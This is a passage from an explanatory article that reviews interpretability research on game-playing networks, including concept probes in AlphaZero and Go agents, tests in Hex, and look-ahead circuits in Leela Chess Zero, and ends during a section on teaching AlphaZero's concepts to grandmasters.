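Here each c is a concept's value, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of v. When the only concepts were the differences in piece numbers, the fitted weights settled near the piece values in beginners' books after about 128,000 training steps. With six broader Stockfish concepts, material mattered early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. Imbalance ended with almost no weight, which fits its disappearance from the later layers.

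These weights show which concepts the value estimate varies with, but not how much of the estimate the six concepts together explain, because a concept can have a large weight even when the overall fit is poor. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that AlphaZero's judgement can be explained in human terms than the close match in piece values suggests.

### Openings and Kramnik's reading of the games

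AlphaZero's openings changed at about the same time as its concepts. An untrained network gives all 20 legal first moves roughly equal probability. After 25,000 training steps the probabilities of 1.e4 and 1.d4 rose quickly, and by 60,000 steps the combined probability of four standard replies to 1.e4 had risen from 20% to 80%.

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over time. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety by entropy, which is 4.32 bits for 20 equally likely moves and 0 if everyone plays the same one. AlphaZero's entropy fell to 2.86 bits on average. In recorded human games, entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone played 1.e4, to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is uneven because the human archive contains mostly games by fairly strong players,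 while AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner.

The openings also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, which begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, two of four runs gave about 90% of the probability to 3…Nf6, and the other two gave almost as much to 3…a6. Human players consider the two moves about equally good. An annotator with only one of these networks could easily have written that AlphaZero strategically prefers one of them, but a retrained network would have had an even chance of preferring the other.

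Before seeing any of the probe results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, compared successive versions of AlphaZero by reading the games they played against each other. He concluded that the version at 16,000 training steps evaluated material crudely and lost pieces in exchanges, which the version at 32,000 steps exploited. By 64,000 steps the main improvement was in king safety, and the network made long-term sacrifices that its predecessor underestimated. At 128,000 steps it predicted much better which attacks would work, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend and win with the extra material.

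This order, material first and king safety later, agrees with the weights in the value experiment. Kramnik had not seen those weights, so the agreement is some evidence for the order, but he too was looking for the kinds of things that chess players have names for.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To check this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the researchers ran 1,000 games from each set for each pair of versions. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. These differences are small, and the quiet openings also ended in more draws, which alone could shrink the measured gain. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial.

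### Using Go players' comments as labels

Many Go concepts have no agreed formula. No program reliably detects *sente*, for example, which means roughly having the initiative. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used human reviewers' comments as labels. They collected 9,524 full-size games with 458,182 comments from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games. They picked the 30 most common Go terms and trained probes to predict, from the network's activations on a position, whether the comment on that position mentioned each term.

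The study probed two policy networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and reached a good amateur level, about 1900 Elo, on a public server. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by self-play and was far stronger. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a position whose comment mentions the term above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
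|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Requiring an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Tomlin and colleagues repeated the test with 60 ordinary words to check whether comments are predictable in general. The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the ordinary words. They were also easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one with the same design.

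A low probe score may be due to inaccurate labels. Labels based on reviewers' comments can be inaccurate because reviewers often don't mention an atari that both players can see, and they mention things that never happened in the game. When Tomlin and colleagues instead used written rules to label patterns on the board, such as walls and cuts, probes scored an average of 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for words in comments. Probes found the rule-based patterns in early layers, and words were easiest to predict from later ones.

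Across words, the scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97. How hard a term is to detect therefore depends mostly on the term and its labels, and very little on which network is probed. The presence of these concepts also can't explain why ELF OpenGo is so much stronger, since a network of amateur strength contains nearly as much of what the probes detect.

### Adding a test of behaviour in Hex

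In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. One basic concept is the bridge, two of a player's stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the stones are effectively connected. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9 × 9 board for the bridge and eight other concepts.

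They built the boards themselves, 2,500 for each concept. To make boards without the concept, they moved the pattern's stones to random cells, keeping the number of stones the same so that a probe couldn't succeed by counting. As a further control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but made it meaningless in Hex, and trained a second probe on the result. They defined selectivity as the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. It was high for concepts that could decide the game at once and somewhat lower for those that would matter only later.

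Lovering and colleagues then checked whether the agent could use the concepts it had encoded. For each of the seven concepts that help a player connect, they made 100 boards on which the agent would lose unless it played the move the concept requires. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven.

The agent did less well with the other two concepts, which are about where not to play. To test these, the researchers let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it filled a cell that it should have left alone. A dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect the result, whoever fills it, and the trained agent still played in dead cells in 25% of the tests. It may have done so despite having learned the concept, because training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won game isn't penalized. In one winning position, 49 of 100 continuations took longer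 than necessary. The tests for useful concepts therefore leave only one way to win, since an agent that ignores a bridge when it has three other winning moves may still have learned what the bridge is for.

Lovering and colleagues tested behaviour as well as activations, so they could also see the order of learning. The agent began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes began to improve, and it passed them with search before the policy network could pass them alone. They conclude that the agent first finds the concepts through search and the network learns them later in training.

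Lovering and colleagues point out that an agent could pass the tests for useful concepts just by learning to interrupt chains, because the opponent is about to complete a chain on every one of those boards. The agent would not need seven, or even two, separate concepts. Pass rates did differ a little between concepts, which is some evidence that the agent learned more than this. The study also didn't check whether the agent fails on the same boards as the probe, which would have tied the activations more closely to the behaviour.

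### Human concepts in a chess transformer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that Anian Ruoss and colleagues had built. The network reads a chess position as a line of text and plays without search. Lomasov's group put its strength at 2750 Elo in ordinary chess but "closer to amateur level" in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. They gave no rating for Chess960, so the size of the drop is unclear.

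The researchers used chess positions from a published set that experts had labelled by strategic theme, choosing six themes, including knight outposts and control of the centre. For Chess960, they had experts label 240 new positions, 40 for each theme. They tried three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network.

In ordinary chess, the best probes reached 77% to 86% accuracy, depending on the theme. These scores came from early layers, and by layer 15 accuracy had typically dropped to 50-65%. When Lomasov and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, the accuracy of the best kind of probe on knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Across all themes and probes, accuracy dropped by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, less than the "10-20%" in their summary.

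Lomasov and colleagues conclude that early layers represent chess much as people do, that deeper layers move towards "alien" representations, and that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their results could have more ordinary explanations. They report no baseline from the raw position or an untrained network, so some of the probes' accuracy in early layers may come from the board description, which has passed through only a couple of layers by then. Two of their three probes also read the activations as the network processes its chosen move. If that move pushes the g-pawn, a probe for "advancement of the f, g or h pawn" may need no other information.

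Linear probes do score lower in deep layers for some concepts, but a probe can fail to detect a concept that the network has already used. This may have happened with material imbalance in AlphaZero. Many of AlphaZero's concepts remained detectable through the last layer.

The Chess960 results are also hard to interpret because a probe can fail to transfer even when the network still represents the concept. When Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on Chess960 alone, accuracy was often even lower. They suggest that such positions are harder for the network, but the probes may also have had too little data, since 40 examples of a concept are very few for fitting 1,024 weights.

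Probe accuracy for control of the centre fell by only 1.5 to 5.3 points in Chess960, while the network's play fell from grandmaster strength to near amateur strength. If both reports are right, a network can play badly in positions where a probe can still detect a useful concept in it.

### Objections to probing

The main objection to probing is that a probe may find information the network never uses. A linear probe can read the number of pieces on each side from the raw board and from every layer, whether or not that number affects the next move. Behavioural tests like those in Hex are a partial answer, because they show that the agent can act as the concept requires. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) instead derives move probabilities from each layer of Leela Chess Zero and calculates how much those moves would raise or lower each Stockfish 8 concept on average. This measures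 which concepts each layer's preferred moves promote, regardless of what a probe might decode. But a move that improves king safety may have been chosen for another reason, and only changing the activations can show that the concept affected the choice.

Critics also object that researchers find only what they have labelled. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* calls the reliance on human knowledge a bias that limits what people can discover. Labels can miss even quite ordinary features. In the AlphaZero game with 7.d5, the important feature after 8.Nh4 was a black pawn that couldn't capture without losing the bishop behind it. McGrath and colleagues' concept for pinned pawns covered only pawns pinned to the king, so it would have missed this one.

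Labels can also contain debatable judgements. Stockfish's threat score depends on which threats exist and how much each is worth, so a low r² could mean that AlphaZero's network doesn't compute the threats or that it weighs them differently. Probes for a narrower label, whether a player can capture the queen, were accurate, so the network does compute at least some threats. More labels won't necessarily solve the problem, though. When McGrath and colleagues broke down the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

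A third difficulty is that concepts occur together, so a probe for one may be detecting another. Tomlin and colleagues included "opponents" among their ordinary words, and probes predicted it with a score of 0.85 for one network and 0.89 for the other, higher than for most Go terms. Presumably neither network represents the word, and the probes detect the kinds of position in which reviewers use it more often. A probe for king safety could likewise be detecting the stage of the game, since kings are usually more exposed in some stages than in others. Testing on unseen positions does not reveal the problem, because the same correlation holds there.

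To separate the two concepts, researchers can test the probe on positions where one varies and the other doesn't, as Lovering and colleagues did by matching the number of stones. Chess doesn't always allow this. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is under attack while shielding its own king from the attacking piece. Moving the queen out of danger would leave the king in check, so researchers can't change whether the queen can be captured without changing something else about the position. They can edit the network's activations instead, but this may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and its next move may then mean little.

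## Finding plans and calculation inside a network

A plan concerns moves the agent has yet to make, unlike king safety, which is a fact about the current position. To find a plan inside a network, researchers have to test whether the network represents what it will do later and whether that representation affects the move it makes now.

A probe can show that a network represents a later move, but not that this representation affects its current move. Testing that requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change the representation and see whether the network's choice changes. Researchers have looked for plans in Dota 2, Go and chess agents, but in the Dota 2 study they read the activations without changing them.

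### Predicting OpenAI Five's next target

OpenAI Five uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, the network keeps part of the old state and adds new information. OpenAI trained the agent to value rewards many minutes away, but each training update traced the effects of its actions through only 16 steps, about two seconds of play. If the agent pursues any aim for longer than that, the hidden state is one of the few places where the aim could be stored.

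Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small networks to predict the future from this hidden state alone. Their prediction targets included:

- the part of the map that a hero will reach
- the towers that the hero will destroy, and the buildings that the enemy will destroy
- the gold the hero will earn, and its coming kills and deaths
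- the winner of the game

For an event such as the fall of a tower, the correct answer at step t was

y(t) = max(γ · y(t + 1), x(t))

where x(t) is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The answer is therefore close to 1 just before the event, about 0.37 when the event is 900 steps away, and close to 0 if it is very distant or never happens. A single number covers both whether the tower will fall and how soon.

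OpenAI Five trained on 34-second slices of play, so the predictor had no label for an attack a minute away. Raiman and colleagues instead used the predictor's own estimate at the end of the slice as the label, discounting it for earlier moments. Agents learn to estimate their chance of winning in much the same way.

Raiman and colleagues report results for predictions 30 to 90 seconds ahead, although the study's summary describes plans "minutes before they are executed". They tested the predictors on 1,000 self-play games and plotted recall, the share of events that the predictors caught, and a score that also penalises false alarms. They gave no numerical values for either, so readers can only estimate accuracy from the plots. Predictions were earlier and better with hidden states from later in training.

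In the first game against the world champions, OG, the predictors pointed to the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, the team was about to destroy those towers, and the predictors were already pointing to towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds after that. In the second game, the predictors pointed to a tower in the enemy base but stopped when an enemy hero came to defend it.

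Raiman and colleagues call this evidence of planning, but the hidden state may just be a good summary of the situation. A good commentator could make similar predictions, because five heroes walking towards a weak tower will probably attack it. The predictors also forecast which buildings the enemy would destroy, something the agent doesn't decide. These forecasts kept improving throughout the 56,000 versions of the agent, while forecasts of its own team's targets peaked after about 10,000. The predictors were more flexible than linear probes, so some of the forecasting could have happened in the predictors rather than the agent. Raiman and colleagues report no comparison with predictors trained on the raw game state.

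To test whether the hidden state held a plan or only a forecast, the researchers could have copied it from a moment when the predictors pointed to the left tower into a similar moment when they pointed to the middle tower, then watched where the heroes went. Without such a test, the study shows that the hidden state contains information about the next minute of play, but not that the agent acts on it. It also leaves open whether OpenAI Five's early buybacks served a planned attack.

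### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

In a Go ladder, the attacker reduces a group of stones to one liberty (an adjacent empty point) and threatens to capture the group by filling that point. The defender extends the group to gain a second liberty, and the attacker fills one of the two. This repeats in a staircase across the board until the defender reaches the edge and loses the group. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands on the path, the group connects to it and escapes. The best move in one corner can therefore depend on a single stone in the opposite corner. People usually work out whether a ladder succeeds by imagining the moves in order.

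Unlike KataGo, Leela Zero receives no ladder information as input, but it can still judge simple ladders. A 2023 study examined how its policy network does this without tree search. The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and each layer adds its results to its input. A channel therefore tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer. Channel 166, for example, resembles a map of good moves through almost all the layers.

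This persistence made it possible to predict behaviour from the network's weights. The network stores its evaluation of passing mostly along the top edge of the board, but the weights showed that activity in the third row from the bottom also adds a little to it. The network should therefore be more likely to pass when the best moves are in that row. It was two or three times as likely to pass in such a position as in the same position rotated, although rotating the board makes no difference in Go.

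For ladders, the researchers built 50 pairs of boards that differed only in the breaker. Without a breaker, the policy network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40%, and with one, 3.4%. They then used activation patching, which means running the network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another. Here they ran the board without a breaker and inserted activations from the board with one. They measured the effect as

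(patched − without breaker) / (with breaker − without breaker)

where each term is the logarithm of the probability of the ladder move. The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing, and 100% if the network responds as though the breaker were on the board.

Replacing channel 118's activations in the first five layers, a change of only 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a drop in the ladder move's probability from about 40% to 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. The original and replacement activations both came from proper Go positions, so the patch is less likely than an arbitrary edit to push the network into a meaningless state, although no single position would produce the mixture.

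Information can travel only two points across the board per layer. In one example, the breaker was too far away to influence the ladder move before the fourth layer, and channel 118 registered it about as soon as this limit allowed.

Channel 118 apparently registers a stone on the relevant diagonal without reading the ladder, and other parts of the network work out whether the stone matters. When the researchers moved an attacking stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel hardly changed, while the network's choice of move changed completely. The parts that judge whether the stone matters are much harder to isolate. Even the computation that forms channel 118 is spread widely, and the 154 most important combinations of layer and channel recovered only 31.5% of the ladder judgement.

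Ladders running in the other three directions seem to have their own similar channels. The network also evaluated ladders poorly when the part already on the board was unusually short or long, probably because players rarely play ladders out and few such ladders appeared in its training data. A person who reads the moves one at a time would not have this trouble. The study therefore shows clearly what influences the current move, but found no representation of future moves.

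### A knight sacrifice in Leela Chess Zero

Future moves are easier to look for in Leela Chess Zero's network, a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It updates them over 15 layers, using components called attention heads to pass information between squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a square's activations contain information about a piece that will land there later. The paper studied the network without tree search. The network is still strong without it, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

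In one of the study's puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6 with check. Black can only take it with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The study counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. The network receives only the starting position, in which h4 is empty.

Activation patching on this puzzle takes five steps:

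1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability p of the knight move.
2. Change a detail that ruins the sacrifice, and run the network on the altered position. In this case the change was on h6, between h4 and the black king.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but after one chosen layer replace the activations on one chosen square with those from the altered position.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how far the log odds of the knight move, log(p / (1 − p)), have fallen.
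5. Repeat this for every square and layer.

In early layers, h6 matters most because the two inputs differ only there. In late layers, g6 matters most because the network scores a move from the activations on its start and end squares. In the middle layers, around layer 10, h4 matters most. Nothing has happened on h4 yet, and the knight move doesn't touch it, so the network must have gathered information there that bears on the rook's later move.

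The pattern held on average over 22,500 puzzles. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from patching any of the other 61 squares, which exclude the first move's landing square and the altered square, averaged 0.55.

The result depends on how the position is altered. A black pawn attacking g6 would have made the knight move bad for an obvious reason, and the experiment would have shown little about planning. The researchers therefore had a program try a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. The program kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10% but hardly affected a much weaker network, which has 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million. From these, it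 chose the change that altered the weaker network's move probabilities least.

They selected the puzzles with the same weak network. Starting from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept only those that met three conditions:

- The weak network gave none of the player's correct moves more than 10%.
- Leela gave each of them at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was easy to predict.

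Only 2.5% of the puzzles passed. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move. The reply usually captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two moves landed on different squares. The results therefore cover sharp tactics that Leela solves, and don't show how it chooses a quiet move in an ordinary position.

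### Attention heads and the 92% probe

If information about the rook's move sits on h4, it has to reach g6 before it can affect the knight move. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time and found that head 12 in layer 12 mattered far more than the rest. Each head has 4,096 entries, which set how much information each square takes from every other. In 29.8% of puzzles, this head's largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's.

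They set only that entry to zero. In over 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect. This is strong evidence that the connection matters in some puzzles, but in most puzzles its effect was below 1.5. When the first two moves landed on different squares, the other entries together mattered more.

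Other heads connect squares according to how pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 whose connections resemble knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. To consider a rook on h4, a network must compute what the rook would attack from there, and the rook heads could provide this. The researchers tested the idea on puzzles with more than three moves. In the heads that match the moving piece, they blocked information leaving the third move's square, except to the piece's starting square, so that the network could still consider the move but not its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

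They also trained a probe to find the third move. It scores each square y by comparing its activations with those on the first move's square:

score(y) = (U**h**(y)) · (V**h**(first)) + c

Here **h** stands for the activations on a square, and the probe learns U, V and c. The softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe picked the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. A second probe identified the square the piece would move from.

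The probe's 92% accuracy applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single clear line. The researchers also had to give the probe the first move's destination square, which they took from Leela's own choice. The probe's accuracy shows that the network represents the later move, but the evidence that this representation affects the current move comes from the patching and blocked-connection experiments.

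The square of the opponent's reply had no special importance, even when it differed from the first move's square. This fits look-ahead less well than the other findings do. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply was usually obvious in these puzzles, or that ignoring it wouldn't make the first move look any worse.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to lines of five and seven moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe found the seventh move's square more often than it did on an untrained network, but its accuracy was low, so the network's look-ahead seems to end at about seven moves.

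The effect depended heavily on which moves shared a square. It was strong when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, but weak when the player's next move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. This seemed to hold whether the exchange came at the start of the line or later. The head that Jenner and colleagues found also carried information from the fifth move, and was most active when the line ended in checkmate. Another head contributed more in long lines without a mate.

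Jenner and colleagues had studied one line of play at a time, whereas Cruz used 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good first moves roughly equal probability. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The network therefore seems to weigh the later consequences of both moves, which is closer to tree search. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

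### When the network finds the move and drops it

Researchers can also follow the choice of move through the layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, discussed earlier for its measure of what each layer's preferred moves promote, does this by switching off the contributions of all later layers and letting the network choose a move. The resulting players competed in a tournament:

| Last layer used | None | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | All |
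|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

The network's ranking of the moves has almost nothing in common with its final ranking until the last few layers. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it first ranked queen moves highest, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and ranked the winning knight sacrifice highest only at the end.

In other puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the full network played a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* calls these "forgotten puzzles" and reports 8,648 that passed filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. Of these, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

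The network still showed signs of look-ahead in the puzzles it failed to solve. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the same connection in layer 12 again lowered the probability of the winning move. In 97% of the unsolved puzzles, the network's value estimate was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

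The study attributes the forgotten puzzles to a learned preference for safe play that takes over in the last layers. To test this, the researchers changed the activations after layer 13 so that the network would give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved.

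This is good evidence that the network fails some puzzles because it plays cautiously, but weaker evidence that caution overrides a solution it has already calculated. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Chess puzzles usually reward sacrifices and checks, so a network that plays more aggressively will do better on them even where no layer had already found the solution.

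Someone who found the winning line in the activations and predicted that the network would play it would have been wrong in thousands of positions. But the prediction would often be right for the full engine. With the search settings used in training, the search visited the correct move more than any other move in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles.

### Calculation or many patterns?

A network could produce many of these results without calculating ahead. It might have learned from many similar positions that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when the king is on h8, the queen guards g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would also have learned exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check. This network would still need information about h4 and h6, so patching h4 would hurt its performance. A probe could learn that this pattern usually goes with a rook move to h4,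 so the 92% accuracy is consistent with both explanations.

A network that calculates uses a general procedure to work out what follows a move, so it can handle combinations unlike any in its training data, whereas a network that relies on learned patterns can handle only combinations similar to those it has learned. There are many possibilities in between, since a pattern might cover one square, a whole file or every mate by a rook.

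The network uses the same parts in many different positions, which is the best evidence that it follows a general procedure. The rook heads help work out what a rook would do from whichever square it lands on, and one head carries information back from both the third and the fifth move. The third move of one line also affects the network's choice between two lines. This fits calculation better than pattern recognition, although a network could learn to compare two familiar patterns.

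Other results suggest that the networks learned specific patterns rather than a general procedure. The chess network handles a line differently depending on whether it contains a recapture or ends in mate, which would be less likely if it used a general procedure. The Go network has separate channels for each ladder direction and has trouble with ladders of unusual length, which also suggests patterns. In some positions, Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is about to die, as KataGo does with ring-shaped groups, so it probably hasn't learned a general way to count liberties.

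A study of a different chess network gives further evidence for patterns. Maia-3 imitates human players and takes a rating as input, so researchers can make it play like a weaker or stronger person without changing its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

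average depth = Σ (layer × effect of removing the head) / Σ (effect of removing the head)

Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks of king and queen, and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by other pieces. If the extra depth came from longer calculation, it should be greatest for the longest mates. Litman compared each solution with the best other move in the same position and found an additional shift of 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. The shift depended more on the kind of move than on the length of the line, and was by far the largest for knight forks.

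This is only indirect evidence about Leela, because Maia-3 learned to copy people's moves, including their mistakes. Litman also measured how computation shifts between layers when the rating changes, and a network could calculate longer lines without shifting computation to later layers.

The results best fit a network that can look a few moves ahead in certain kinds of tactical line, using chess-specific parts that it reuses across many positions. The network has only 15 layers for this, whereas a tree search can continue for as long as it has time.

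A more direct test would train a network both to choose moves and to recognise forced mates, but leave one kind of mate out of the recognition training. The network would still learn to play the moves that lead to that mate. It should be able to follow those moves and recognise the mate at the end if it calculates, but miss the mate if it relies on patterns. The omitted kind would have to be broad, such as every mate on the back rank, because a network could recognise a single missing pattern from its similarity to others.

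## Finding concepts people lack and teaching them

Probes can find only concepts that people have labelled, and the experiments on look-ahead needed someone to choose which later move to test. If AlphaZero has learned something about chess that nobody has a word for, neither method will find it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to four of the world's best players. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, was published in 2025.

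The method represents each concept by a concept vector **v**, a direction in the space of activations. As in a linear probe, the strength of the concept in a position is **v** · **z**, where **z** holds the position's activations. Schut and colleagues derived **v** from AlphaZero's preference for some lines of play over others, rather than from human-supplied labels as a probe would. They first checked the method on labelled concepts. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's post on Lichess, these included open files, space and particular openings.

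### Choosing the positions and layers

People probably know most of what AlphaZero learned early in its training. Schut and colleagues therefore compared an earlier version of AlphaZero with a later one that was 75 Elo points stronger, which gives the later version an expected score of about 61% against the earlier one. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions' policies ranked different moves first.

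To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues compared the activations that AlphaZero's network produces on its own games with those it produces on grandmasters' games. They measured the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions it covers. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy part of the network, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board inputs had nearly equal ranks, 728 and 730, so the gap does not come from a wider variety of boards at the input. The researchers searched these two layers and take the gap as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain knowledge that human games lack. This evidence is indirect, because an unusual arrangement of pieces can add a direction without any useful idea behind it.

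### Finding a concept vector

AlphaZero's tree search supplies the comparisons. From a given position, Schut and colleagues took the line that the search preferred and several inferior lines, which branch off from it at different moves. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero may have chosen between those arbitrarily. They then looked for the vector that solves

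minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to **v** · **z**⁺(t) ≥ **v** · **z**⁻(t, j) for every t and j

where **z**⁺(t) holds the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and **z**⁻(t, j) holds those after t moves of the inferior line that starts at move j. The concept must therefore be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is only better than its near neighbours.

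A network with two activations is enough to show how this works. All the numbers here are invented.

| Point in the line | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| After two moves | (5, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, −1) |

A vector of zeros satisfies the constraints as Schut and colleagues print them, and costs nothing. The example therefore requires the preferred line to score at least 1 more than the inferior one:

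2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1 and 4v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1

Since 2v₁ + v₂ is at most 2(|v₁| + |v₂|), the sum |v₁| + |v₂| must be at least 0.5. The vector (0.5, 0) reaches this minimum and also meets the other constraint, because 4 × 0.5 = 2. The preferred line then scores 1.5 and 2.5, and the inferior line scores 0.5 both times. The vector (0, 1) meets the constraint after one move but not after two, so adding comparisons can rule out candidates.

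The solution uses only one of the two activations because the solver minimises the sum of absolute values, which keeps most weights at zero, as it does with the linear probes. Minimising the sum of squares instead would give (0.4, 0.2), which uses both activations.

Comparing eight moves with three inferior lines gives at most 24 inequalities, while a vector in layer 19 has 16,384 unknowns. Some vector will therefore nearly always satisfy the inequalities, whether or not the plan rests on an idea that applies in other positions. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to fit only a single position, and they used two filters to remove those vectors.

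### Filtering for teachability and novelty

To pass the teachability filter, a concept has to help a weaker network play. Schut and colleagues looked for other positions in which the same vector separates the preferred line from an inferior one. They call these positions prototypes. For a student, they took the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to minimise

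Σ KL(teacher's move probabilities, student's move probabilities)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge. They then counted how often student and teacher chose the same move in the remaining prototypes. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The students taught with prototypes improved much more than those trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set, a student played a concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. But the students taught with prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes may simply be better teaching material, with clearer plans than an average position. Training a student on one concept's prototypes and testing it on another's would help show whether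 it had learned that specific concept or something more generally useful.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human games once more. Schut and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a table of numbers into basic directions, on the activations from each set of games. They then rebuilt every concept vector from k of these directions and computed

novelty = error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games

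A concept passed only if this score was positive for every k tested. The score depends on which positions occur in the games, since all the activations come from AlphaZero's network. A concept could therefore pass because grandmasters seldom reach the positions where it applies, even if they would understand it at once. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept that passes may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material for activity, but they argue that it can still be new in the positions where AlphaZero applies it.

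The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in every 1,000 survived.

### Four grandmasters

The Lichess post names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, each of whom has held a world title. Every player received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

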